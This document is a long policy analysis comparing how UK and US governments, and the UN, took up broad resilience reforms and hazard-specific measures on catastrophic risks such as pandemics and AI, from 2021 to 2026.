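*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made 19 recommendations on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience: six on risk management, five on AI, four on biosecurity and four on research. Eight other specialists, most of them at Oxford or Cambridge, contributed. The report also graded how much attention the government already paid to each area. Biosecurity got the lowest grade, between limited attention and almost none, while risk management and AI both got the grade for limited attention.

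They gave yearly costs for about half of the requests. These came to £14.1 million for risk management, £2.3 million for AI and £2 million for biosecurity, plus a single prize of £3 million. The most expensive item, at £35 million a year, was free computing power for research on AI safety and socially useful applications of AI.

The main broad request was for "three lines of defence", a way of managing risk that banks and other large companies use. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks, the second is a central office that oversees them, and the third is an independent auditor who checks whether the system works. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adapts this system for government. Eight small units inside departments would each take charge of particular extreme risks. A chief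 risk officer would oversee the units, and a National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13 would audit the system from outside government. The three lines would cost about £4.1 million a year, and Ord wanted roughly the same again for the first projects, for a total of £8.26 million.

Ord gave volcanic ash as an example of a risk the existing system could miss. Officials added it to the national risk assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s had shown that such an event was likely.

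Ord's broad plan included some risk-specific work. *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, gave a budget for each of the eight units. The largest, £514,000 a year, was for biological security and included a post for a project such as DNA screening, so the broad request would have paid a civil servant to work on the specific one. In this version, a deputy national security adviser replaced the chief risk officer. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in running or joining the new bodies, so neither money nor staff should have been a serious obstacle.

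In December 2021, the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that the right response to unpredictable dangers was "generalised resilience". It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the ministries and headed by a chief risk officer, that would set standards and audit departments against them. This proposal combined Ord's second and third lines in one body. Although the committee favoured general resilience, it also thought biological threats needed their own plan. It wanted ministers to renew the 2018 Biological Security Strategy and carry it out, and called the failure to do so a significant gap in the country's preparedness.

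### The government's first answer

In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), UK ministers accepted nine of the committee's 30 recommendations, agreed with "the principle" of 18, refused two and left one to a separate review. They accepted parts of several of the 18, but agreeing with a principle often committed them to very little. The two they refused were a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency.

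The proposal for an independent office under a chief risk officer was among the 18. Ministers promised to consider it further once two reviews had reported, but warned against "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". The worry is reasonable, because a department may stop treating its risks as its own problem if a central official is in charge of risk. The three-lines model is supposed to prevent this by leaving each risk with the department that already has it and having the centre only check. But Ord's list of duties for the chief risk officer began with "overall responsibility for risk management across Government", which invites the confusion ministers feared. Their objection is much weaker against a separate auditor, who would not manage any risks.

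The government was more receptive on the national risk assessment, which had looked two years ahead. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had asked for a horizon "well beyond two years", and the Lords committee wanted five years, with a 15-year assessment of unlikely, unpredictable, slow-moving or especially serious risks. Ministers agreed to look up to five years ahead where they thought it appropriate, but kept malicious risks at two years because they considered anything longer too uncertain. The longer horizon therefore at first excluded the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen, one of the dangers that advocates most wanted it to cover.

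Ministers also pointed out that much of the all-hazards approach already existed. Officials used the likely effects of every risk in the assessment to set a common benchmark for general capabilities, and added specialised capabilities only where a risk was unusually damaging. Advocates of broad measures were therefore mainly asking Britain for better checks on a system it already had.

### What became of each request

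The table shows what happened to the main requests from *Future Proof* and the Lords committee up to July 2026, when the government last reported on both its resilience and biological security programmes.

| Request | Government's commitment | Delivery by July 2026 | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | "Further consideration" (2022) | No such post in central government | None |
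| Independent audit body | Refused; expert panels instead (2025) | One pilot, in December 2025 | None reported |
| Longer horizon for the national risk assessment | Up to five years for some risks (2022) | Two to five years, plus an analysis of 26 chronic risks | More information for planners |
| Ministerial committee on resilience | Accepted (2022) | One new committee in 2022, another in 2024 | A route for officials to take problems to ministers |
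| Red team to challenge plans | Pilot promised (2025) | Challenge to the 2026 assessment of 23 response capabilities | Officials say they are working on the weaknesses |
| Renewed biological strategy | Accepted (2022) | Strategy in 2023, yearly reports since 2024 | Named departments for 15 outcomes |
| Prize for metagenomic testing of patients | None for a prize | Testing at 18 NHS sites | Diagnosis in about seven hours instead of two to three days |
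| Screening of all DNA orders | Voluntary guidance (2024) | No decision on a law | Survey of uptake done, results not in the progress report |
| Tracking of AI progress | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Model testing and a yearly report on trends | More information for ministers |

No entry in the last column is a measured reduction in catastrophic risk. The faster diagnosis comes closest, since it helps patients and might one day help doctors recognise a new disease sooner. For most of the general reforms, the visible effects are more documents and meetings.

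### General resilience from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 ministers published the Resilience Framework, their plan for emergencies of all kinds. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed its emphasis on preventing crises and its promise to track how much departments invest in resilience. But it complained that the government still did too little to separate managing a risk from overseeing and checking it, and that ministers had not mentioned a chief risk officer. A witness before a UK Parliament committee similarly said that neither the chief risk officer nor an independent resilience institute had come about and that ambition was "lacking".

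Responsibility in central government stayed divided, although the advocates had wanted one senior person to answer for all of it. When the Public Accounts Committee (2024) took evidence on resilience, its witnesses included the Cabinet Office's resilience director, the director of its crisis unit and the head of the government risk profession, who worked in the finance function.

The structure has also changed repeatedly. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its emergency staff into a Resilience Directorate for long-term preparation and a COBR unit, named after the government's emergency meetings, for immediate crises. A year later the UK Government (2023) credited the split with "more stability and capacity for both tasks". In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged the two again. The UK Government (2026), in its first yearly report on the Resilience Action Plan, called the merger a "pivot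 to practical delivery". Each arrangement may have had advantages, but *Future Proof* had warned that urgent work pushes long-term risk aside, and the merger makes this more likely. In the year to July 2026 the combined directorate dealt with heatwaves, three winter storms, two attacks on Jewish communities, a meningitis outbreak and the effects of a war in the Middle East.

The ministerial committee has a similar history. The Lords committee had asked ministers to bring back a former subcommittee on threats and hazards. Ministers instead set up a replacement by March 2022. After the 2024 election, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, established another, the National Security Council (Resilience). Each government accepted that ministers need such a committee but preferred to create its own.

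The most substantial general reform is probably the Amber Book, the manual for central government's response to emergencies, which appeared in its current form in April 2025. In an update for the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) describes the manual as "risk agnostic". The manual sets out who does what in any emergency that affects the whole country. In a national blackout, for example, the energy department works with the grid operator to restore power, other departments look after hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office coordinates decisions.

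Officials then used the Amber Book to write a separate internal plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan sets out when the Cabinet Office should take over from the lead department, what structures it will use and what data it will need. A broad reform therefore produced risk-specific plans, as advocates of better risk governance hope such reforms will. Outsiders can't judge the plans because the government hasn't published them.

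In July 2025 ministers published the Resilience Action Plan, which replaced the Framework as the main statement of policy. Alongside it they released the first public analysis of chronic risks, which can weaken a country over years. The analysis covers 26 of these risks under seven themes, including biosecurity, technology and geopolitics. It fulfils a 2022 promise to treat them separately from sudden emergencies, and partly provides the long view that the Lords committee wanted.

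A longer horizon helps only if officials use it to examine the right dangers. In their July 2026 report, ministers describe AI's risks to jobs and social trust, and the risks of cyberattacks and deepfakes, but they don't mention AI systems that escape human control, the largest risk in Ord's estimates. A five-year horizon is long enough to include the forecasts that the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano made later that year, so a short horizon no longer explains the omission.

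### What ministers refused or weakened

The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a single emergency strategy for the whole United Kingdom and an independent statutory body to check preparedness. The government refused both in 2025. It called a single strategy "unwieldy", because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control much of their own emergency planning, and argued that the Action Plan, the risk assessment and the plans for catastrophic risks together covered the same material. Refusing the single strategy probably matters little, since the same content can exist in several documents.

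The government's refusal to create the statutory body matters more, because that body was the proposal closest to the hypothetical audit unit. Ministers accepted the argument for outside scrutiny and said it could reduce groupthink. But they thought existing scrutiny, by the National Audit Office and parliamentary committees among others, needed only a modest addition. The government's training body, the UK Resilience Academy, would convene a panel of experts for each major risk in turn, chaired by someone from outside government. The panels would read plans, interview officials and make recommendations, which the government would publish with its response unless they were too sensitive.

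A panel that understands pandemics or power grids may notice more than a general auditor would, and publication would put some pressure on departments to act. But the Cabinet Office gives the Academy its instructions, and ministers can end the arrangement without asking Parliament. The panels were due to start work in April 2026, but by July the UK Government could report only the pilot and was still preparing to launch the full programme. Guidance on what each lead department must do had also been delayed, from the end of 2025 to autumn 2026.

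The refusal is also evidence that an audit unit may be harder to secure than its low cost suggests. Ord's institute would have cost about £1 million a year, and philanthropists might have paid part of that. Ministers still postponed the idea in 2022 and rejected a version of it in 2025, even though the country had been through a pandemic and a public inquiry supported the proposal. An auditor can embarrass the people who decide whether to create one, and this may well be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

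The government has done better in other areas. In 2026 it used a dedicated red team, a group whose job is to find faults, to challenge its assessment of 23 response capabilities. *Future Proof* had proposed a red team costing £800,000 a year. Officials have not published the weaknesses that the government's red team found, so the public can't tell whether they were serious. By July 2026 the Cabinet Office had also trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management.

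The newest part of the general programme concerns a single hazard, war. Ministers have started a Home Defence Programme, with a national exercise in 2027 and new versions of the "War Books" that set out what each department would do. Much of this preparation would be useful in other emergencies. However, the American experience after 2001 suggests that preparing for a hostile enemy can take staff and attention from everything else, and in the UK the same directorate is responsible for home defence and the rest of the general programme.

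### Biological security

The 2018 biological security strategy shows that a risk-specific plan can fail as completely as a general one. In December 2021 the Lords committee complained that the government had not implemented it, and asked for an implementation plan that would let outsiders track progress. Ministers had promised a new strategy for 2022, but it appeared in 2023, under Rishi Sunak. It committed the lead minister to report to Parliament every year and made at least one department responsible for each of its 15 outcomes. These features, more than its focus on one class of hazard, seem to explain why it has fared better than its predecessor, and a general strategy could have them too.

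The sums for risk-specific measures are also much larger than those for general resilience. The pandemic strategy of March 2026 comes with about £1 billion for health protection, including vaccines, treatments, surveillance and the capacity to test the whole population. The UK government has also announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, with £1 billion for the main animal-health laboratory site at Weybridge, £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down and £250 million for Harwell. By comparison, the July 2026 report on the Resilience Action Plan mentions £3.5 million for the year to strengthen emergency planning in five areas and up to £2.5 million for charities and community groups. These figures are not strictly comparable, because general resilience also draws on ordinary departmental budgets and on the police, fire and health services.

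Much of the biological money would be well spent even if nobody ever engineered a pathogen. A new animal-health laboratory helps farmers, and vaccine stocks are useful against natural outbreaks. These benefits make the spending easier to defend in a budget round, but they also mean the headline figures overstate how much the government spends on extinction risk. *Future Proof* objected that ministers barely mentioned laboratory accidents and biological weapons in their 2021 security review. The 2026 progress report discusses both, along with AI-assisted biology and mirror organisms, so official attention has moved towards the dangers advocates emphasise.

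The best evidence of a working capability comes from hospitals. *Future Proof* had proposed a £3 million prize for software that could turn raw genetic data from a patient into a result useful to doctors, so that hospitals could recognise an unexpected pathogen in the first few cases. The government instead built up the service directly. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were setting up or running metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness, compared with a plan for up to 30. In a related programme, analysts detected suspected disease-causing microbes in over 90 per cent of about 900 samples taken over the winter. That shows the method can find ordinary infections, but detecting an organism nobody expects will be the more important test. A separate wastewater monitoring system at 31 sites has so far supported tests for 12 chosen pathogens, and those tests could miss a new one.

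Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, tested the response to one hazard, but planners designed it to help with others too. On a fictional island, the organisers set an outbreak of an enterovirus, one of a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. They kept the details secret so that participants would respond as they might in a real crisis. Over three main days, thousands of people, from ministers to local emergency staff, worked through the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. Planners before 2020 had prepared mainly for influenza, and the choice of an enterovirus corrected that fault. Worst-case planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government plans to publish its findings from the exercise in winter 2026.

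General and specific measures also depended on each other. The Biothreats Radar runs on the data platform of the National Situation Centre, which the government opened in 2021 for emergencies of every kind. Fourteen departments and agencies now use the radar, and officials relied on it in May 2026 during an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship. Without the platform, the health and farming departments would have had to build or buy another way to share the data. The platform, in turn, might have held much less information about disease if there had been no biological strategy.

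The specific programme has moved most slowly on DNA screening. *Future Proof* called for screening in June 2021, and said that Britain should press for regulation if voluntary screening left gaps. Official guidance followed more than three years later. In July 2026 the government was still deciding whether to make that guidance, and its guidance on protecting genetic data, compulsory. It promised to look at options for legislation on the biological strategy "as soon as parliamentary time allows", but did not commit to a date.

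### The AI institute

*Future Proof* had asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI research and £1.5 million to bring technical specialists into government. In 2023 Sunak's government went much further, announcing £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which hired researchers from leading companies and universities to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Labour kept the institute and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security.

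The institute gives ministers a source of evidence that doesn't depend entirely on what AI companies choose to tell them. Its first yearly *Frontier Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered what the most capable models can do. In the biological strategy, the government promises a second to help officials decide policy on AI and biology. But no Act of Parliament created the institute, and it began with no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

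*Future Proof*'s requests had been public for almost two years before the taskforce was created. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the public alarm that followed were what changed in between, so the institute should not be counted as a victory for risk-specific advocacy in general. This sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because the proposals were ready and specialists were available to carry them out when politicians suddenly wanted something to announce. One of those specialists, Jade Leung, had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* and later became the institute's chief technology officer.

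### Money, law, owners and survival

The risk-specific programmes have clearly received more new money. This is some evidence of what ministers find easy to fund, but little evidence of which programme reduces more risk per pound. Laboratories and vaccine stocks inevitably cost much more than a team that examines plans, but a good audit could improve how a department spends a hundred times the audit's cost.

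Broad and risk-specific measures hardly differ in legal force. None of those described here rests on a new Act of Parliament, and British governments seem to avoid new legal duties for either kind. Advocates who wanted a statutory auditor got expert panels, and those who wanted compulsory DNA screening got guidance. Ministers also refused the legal duty on infrastructure operators. In 2025 they consulted on a stronger duty for emergency services and councils to work with charities, then decided to look at alternatives without legal force. The next opportunity for general reform is the review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the 2004 law on emergency planning. The review is due to report in March 2027.

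Responsibility is clearer for biological risks, where anyone can look up which department is responsible for each outcome. For general resilience, the Cabinet Office now leads jointly with a department on each risk that could affect the whole country. This improves on 2020, but it covers only risks that somebody has identified and assigned. Ord's institute was supposed to look for extreme risks that no minister was responsible for. Expert panels that work through the government's risk assessment won't do this, because they start from the risks already listed there.

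Both kinds of programme survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. The biological strategy kept its name, outcomes and 2030 target. The general programme got a new plan, a new committee and a merged directorate, although most of its work continued. A new government can easily present general resilience as its own idea, which helps the subject survive a change of government but makes it harder to hold ministers to earlier promises. Starmer's government left office in 2026, and its successor has had less than five months with either programme.

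### How much credit the advocates can take

Several of these reforms were under way before *Future Proof* came out. Ord and colleagues acknowledge in it that the government had already promised a national resilience strategy, was having its risk assessment reviewed externally and had announced a review of the Biological Security Strategy, without setting a date. Their more distinctive requests were the chief risk officer, the extreme risks institute, the eight departmental units and the metagenomics prize, and ministers adopted none of them in the form proposed. If the report had strongly influenced ministers, these are the requests they would normally have adopted.

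The scale of spending leads to the same conclusion. *Future Proof*'s costed biosecurity requests came to £5 million in the first year. The government later found about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness, two hundred times as much. Covid-19 is a far more likely reason for that spending than the report.

Even the idea of a chief risk officer had many supporters. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) notes "several calls" for the post, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had written that officials across Whitehall were already exploring the three lines of defence. The Lords committee's version resembles Ord's, and he had given evidence to the committee, so he may have influenced its recommendation. If so, the clearest sign of the advocates' influence is a proposal that the government did not adopt.

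Similar language can also make a reform look closer to the original request than it is. Ord and his colleagues wanted "vulnerability assessments", which would examine how strong the country's defences were against each risk. The Lords committee made a similar request, and in 2022 ministers agreed to consider it, crediting the committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering. By 2025 the government had a Risk Vulnerability Tool, but it estimates how many people a given emergency would hit especially hard. That helps anyone planning an evacuation but doesn't show whether the defences would hold. A separate pilot with the Academy, which looks at the country's capability to respond to a wider range of scenarios, is nearer to the original idea.

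In 2022 ministers wrote that they had "identified separately" many of the improvements the Lords committee recommended, but a government has reasons to present reforms as its own idea. Advocates also have an incentive to claim credit, because they must persuade donors that their work has results. Some influence leaves no trace in official documents. A civil servant may use a campaigner's draft without saying so, and repeated questions from outside may stop a promised strategy from being forgotten. The advocates and the Lords committee may have helped most by pressing ministers to carry out a biological strategy that the government had already neglected once.

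### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience since 2024

The Centre, which made both kinds of request, now works mainly on specific hazards, but in 2024 it still had a head of risk management policy, James Ginns. In *How to turn the UK into “resilient Britain”*, he urged the government to adopt the three lines model and appoint a chief risk officer, noting that large companies had taken up the model after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis. A profile by the charity adviser Founders Pledge also lists government risk management as one of the Centre's three main subjects.

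By March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was saying in a job advertisement that it worked on "extreme AI and biological risk". Its policy vacancies from April 2025 to October 2026 were for AI or biosecurity, and in July 2026 it sought contractors to support "our biosecurity and AI policy units", mentioning no third unit. Its work on emergency preparedness has narrowed in the same way. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises the Centre's September 2025 report on Britain's readiness for security incidents involving AI.

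The evidence is not conclusive. Another advertisement from the same week in March 2026 refers only to "extreme risk", and a copy of the Centre's home page on Longterm Wiki still lists government risk management as a core area. Vacancies don't show what existing staff are doing. Most likely, general risk management remains part of the Centre's stated mission, but its team is no longer growing and may no longer exist as a separate team.

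The Centre gives no reason for this in its announcements. Funding may have contributed. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* announces a grant of £4 million over three years, with up to £3 million more to match other donations, and lists it under the funder's AI and biosecurity programmes. But the grant is for general support, so the Centre could presumably spend it on risk governance. The rapid progress of AI would be reason enough to move staff, and so would four years of asking for a chief risk officer without success. Whatever the cause, ministers now face less pressure from the Centre to revisit the proposal they set aside in 2022.

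## What the United States and international bodies did with both kinds of proposal

British ministers refused to give an independent body a legal duty to check preparedness, but in December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Act requires federal officials to assess the risks to human civilisation, plan for the aftermath of a catastrophe and test the plans. Few countries have a law on catastrophic risk as a whole, so the Act is a useful test of what happens to a broad measure after it becomes law.

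### How the Act passed

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) supported it, arguing that federal agencies handled each threat separately, with different priorities and resources, and that nobody had ever assessed the threats together. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* conceded that some people would call the proposed task force unnecessary bureaucracy, but argued that the stakes justified it.

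The bill met little resistance. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records that the committee approved it by voice vote on 3 August. It then became part of the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries smaller bills that have few opponents. The president signed the act on 23 December, exactly six months after Portman and Peters introduced their bill. Low public attention probably helped, since neither party had much to gain from fighting over the bill.

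The bill became much weaker as it moved through Congress. The Senate committee's version required the president to set up an interagency committee within 90 days, with his senior representative as co-chair and the director of national intelligence as a member. It also required him to report on whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate for each catastrophe. Neither provision was in the text that the Congressional Record (2022) printed on 11 October as a proposed amendment to the defence bill.

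The final Act, set out in the U.S. Code, assigns the work to the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA. They must coordinate with officials from the Pentagon, the energy and health departments and more than a dozen other bodies, but the Act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate. It provides no money, and the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the work would cost. Congress also dropped two requirements that would have let outsiders check progress, an unclassified version of the risk assessment and publication of the Department of Homeland Security's response strategy.

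### What the Act requires

The table shows each requirement and what had visibly come of it by December 2026.

| Requirement | Deadline | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress assessing global catastrophic and existential risk | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND published an assessment in October 2024 |
| Annex to each federal operational plan on meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe | None | No public sign of one |
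| National exercise to test the strategy in the annex | One year after the annex | No public sign of one |
| Recommendations to Congress on gaps and new powers | None | No public sign of any |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | No public sign of one |

The assessment must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible threats, however unlikely, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years. The Act defines existential risk as human extinction only, so a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse would not count, although either could still be a global catastrophe.

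The annex is the most ambitious part. It would add a strategy for keeping civilians alive and healthy to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the plans that divide emergency work among agencies. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function and that the armed forces can't help much. A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or a months-long blackout could create such conditions. Few governments plan seriously for conditions that bad, and a good annex would be useful whichever hazard had caused them.

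But Congress set no deadline for the annex, and the later deadlines count from its completion. Until the department completes it, neither the exercise nor the report on the exercise can be overdue. The final Act doesn't require publication, so the department may have written an annex without releasing it. If so, voters and most advocates cannot tell whether it is any good.

The national exercises that FEMA runs are a poor substitute. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* lists a hurricane in 2018, a cyberattack in 2020, and an earthquake with a tsunami and an oil spill in 2022. FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because the agency was busy with Covid-19. The 2026 exercise, which began in April, concerns a major cyber incident. According to Legis1, the research service also found that the government has no formal system for tracking lessons across these exercises,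 and that agencies run their own national drills without coordinating them. An audit unit would exist largely to fix such faults.

The Act also lost its sponsors, as Portman retired from the Senate less than two weeks after the president signed it and Peters did not stand for re-election in 2026. Nobody outside government has a claim under the Act like that of a town waiting for a FEMA grant, so few people complain when the government misses a step the Act requires. In the earlier formula, *a* was high for this measure and *d* has so far been low.

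### The RAND assessment

The department's science directorate and FEMA sought help with the required assessment from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It estimates the likelihood and consequences of each hazard where feasible, and considers whether the risk will change over the next decade.

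These six are the Act's own examples, with AI in place of "emerging technologies". Congress had asked for a comprehensive list, but the main assessments covered hazards already well known in the field. That was a sensible use of limited time, but it meant the assessments didn't cover risks nobody has identified, which are among the best reasons for a broad law.

Willis and colleagues found factors common to the hazards: the rate and nature of technological change, the immaturity of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions between the hazards themselves. A nuclear war, for instance, would wreck the health services that contain epidemics. The list resembles the common drivers Sepasspour describes and has the same weakness as a guide to policy, because an emergency agency can't change most of these factors.

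The law was broad, but some of the advice it led to was to fit risk management to each hazard. Astronomers can find a dangerous asteroid years in advance, and engineers may be able to deflect it. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, so the useful work there is on warning and food. AI and nuclear war depend on human decisions, so they need different tools again.

However, the advice went to a department that controls few of those tools. NASA is mainly responsible for asteroids, and the Pentagon and the energy department are mainly responsible for nuclear weapons. No federal agency had general authority over the training of AI models when RAND published. The interagency committee that Congress dropped would have brought most of these bodies together under someone close to the president.

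The assessment is also going out of date quickly. RAND wrote it before the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and the Act doesn't require another until December 2033, though the department can update it sooner. A ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes much better than AI, even if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are several years too early.

### What "risk-informed" means in Executive Order 14239

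The annex had still not appeared when President Donald Trump began to rewrite federal preparedness policy with Executive Order 14239, signed on 18 March 2025. The order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), instructs officials to review infrastructure policy and to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". A separate clause also tells them to move preparedness and response policy away from all-hazards planning.

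The order defines neither term. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) treats all-hazards planning as "one-size-fits-all", suited to isolated emergencies but not to disruption that spreads from one system to another. Being risk-informed means putting numbers on risks, choosing investments with the highest measurable returns and checking whether they reduce losses. Before Hurricane Katrina, critics had worried instead that one hazard had crowded out the rest.

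Governments can combine the two approaches, as British officials already do. All-hazards planning is about which capacities a government builds, and risk-informed planning is about how it divides money among them. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last weeks and Trump later replaced, also promised to give priority to the greatest risks, so part of the difference is only in the labels. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), a commentary for government contractors, predicts that the new strategy will change how officials judge risks but says it may not immediately change emergency response or funding.

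Advocates of risk-specific measures should not take the order as a victory, because a risk-informed policy still covers every kind of emergency and helps a campaign on engineered pathogens only if officials rank that hazard highly. The 2026 strategy mentions wildfires, cyberattacks and space weather, but it doesn't discuss pandemics or nuclear war, and it presents AI as a technology to promote. It also tells officials to base their numbers on realistic assessments, not on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official could easily put mirror bacteria or a hostile AI system in that category.

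This is hard to reconcile with the Act of 2022, which requires a list that includes very unlikely threats. An executive order can't cancel a statute, but a department with limited staff will usually work first on what the current president wants. The order also requires a review of the 2011 directive on national preparedness, which is the basis for the federal operational plans. If the White House replaces those plans, officials may have to work out where the Act's annex belongs.

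### The shift towards states

The order makes it federal policy that states, local governments and individuals should play a larger part in preparedness. The National Association of Counties' *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* points out that the order itself transfers no duties or costs and mainly produces recommendations. In the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026), Trump explains that states are to build the capacity to handle routine emergencies while the federal government concentrates on the greatest risks and on catastrophes.

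In principle this suits people worried about existential risk, who have long complained that routine disasters take all the attention. Whether it works depends on what happens to staff and equipment. The people managing a global catastrophe would mostly be those who had learned their jobs in floods and fires, and a poor state that can't replace lost federal money will have fewer of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that federal officials expect some catastrophes to exceed the means of even the best-equipped states. It also reports that state and federal officials want enough time to prepare for any change in roles, but the FEMA cuts of 2025 gave some states very little.

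The White House has been slow to produce the documents the order requires. The National Resilience Strategy was due within 90 days, by mid-June 2025, but Trump issued it on 23 June 2026. The order also gave officials 240 days, until November 2025, to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register, which would quantify risks and guide federal budgets. The June 2026 strategy still refers to the register as a future document, and there was no public sign of it by December.

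The register's scope matters more to advocates than its lateness. It is meant to cover "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, related systems and their users. A pandemic could qualify through its effect on users, and an attack with an engineered virus is clearly malign. But a laboratory accident, or a careless developer's loss of control over an AI system, is neither natural nor malign in the ordinary sense of those words. Officials could interpret the phrase broadly, but advocates who want accidents included would do well to ask before the register is published.

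The order shows how quickly presidents can undo one another's work on general resilience. It lists policies for possible revision, including a continuity memorandum and an order that Joe Biden signed on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. The two National Resilience Strategies came out about 17 months apart. Congress may try to settle some of this by law. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025) would keep protection against "all hazards" in the agency's mission, regardless of the White House's current view of the term. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9760 (119th)* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would require a national resilience strategy by law, although it had only reached committee. The president's FEMA Review Council wants to phase in its changes over two to three years, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many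 of them would probably need legislation.

### Global Shield's record

Of the advocacy groups in Washington, Global Shield asks most directly for broad measures. In its Idealist profile, *Global Shield*, it describes itself as the first international advocacy organisation devoted to global catastrophic risk and says it seeks policies that address "all forms" of that risk. Open Philanthropy has given it $2.32 million. Founders Pledge's members and catastrophic-risk fund helped create the group, and Founders Pledge gave it $550,000 to fill an urgent budget gap.

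That is very little money for a campaign in two countries about all catastrophes. Some of it also comes from people mainly interested in particular hazards, since Open Philanthropy classifies its grants to Global Shield under AI and biosecurity. A funder that came to think Global Shield did little for either cause would have an obvious reason to stop giving.

Congress ordered the RAND assessment in December 2022, and the department and FEMA asked for the research because the Act required it. One of Global Shield's funders has credited the group with driving the assessment, but Global Shield seems to have started work only in 2023 or 2024, too late to have caused the legal requirement. It held a policy summit with members of Congress in September 2024, but RAND published its long study the following month and must have nearly finished it by then.

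A weaker version of the claim is possible. The department had missed its deadline, and persistent questions from an outside group could have helped keep the work moving or get the results published. Such influence is real but hard to document, as the British case also showed. The annex is a better test than the assessment of whether Global Shield is good at this, because the legal duty already exists and there is no public record of anyone fulfilling it.

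### Three specific requests in Washington

Advocates of DNA screening have obtained a federal policy, and their request survived a change of party, unlike the 2025 resilience strategy. The Biden administration issued a framework in April 2024 that made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the new policy, whose gaps the opening section described, did not appear until November 2026. For those 18 months or so, nobody could be sure what the rules were.

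Frontier AI rules have fared worse. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. States then acted on their own. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 Trump instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which include the strictest American rules, in court.

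In 2021, the Biden White House asked for about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never provided the money. The request was roughly 0.4 per cent of what the Federation of American Scientists says Covid-19 cost the country.

### The United Nations and the World Health Organization

Governments have been even more cautious about broad measures at the UN. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for shocks that hit many countries and sectors at once. It was to be a set of procedures agreed in advance, not a permanent institution. The procedures would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies as soon as a crisis began, whether the cause was a pandemic, a collapse of digital networks, a disaster in space or something nobody had foreseen.

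A platform of this kind could save weeks at the start of a catastrophe, when governments would otherwise be arguing about who should convene the response. Some states worried that letting a secretary-general declare an emergency could affect their sovereignty. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked the secretary-general only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing authority. They did not commit any money or set up a trigger for action.

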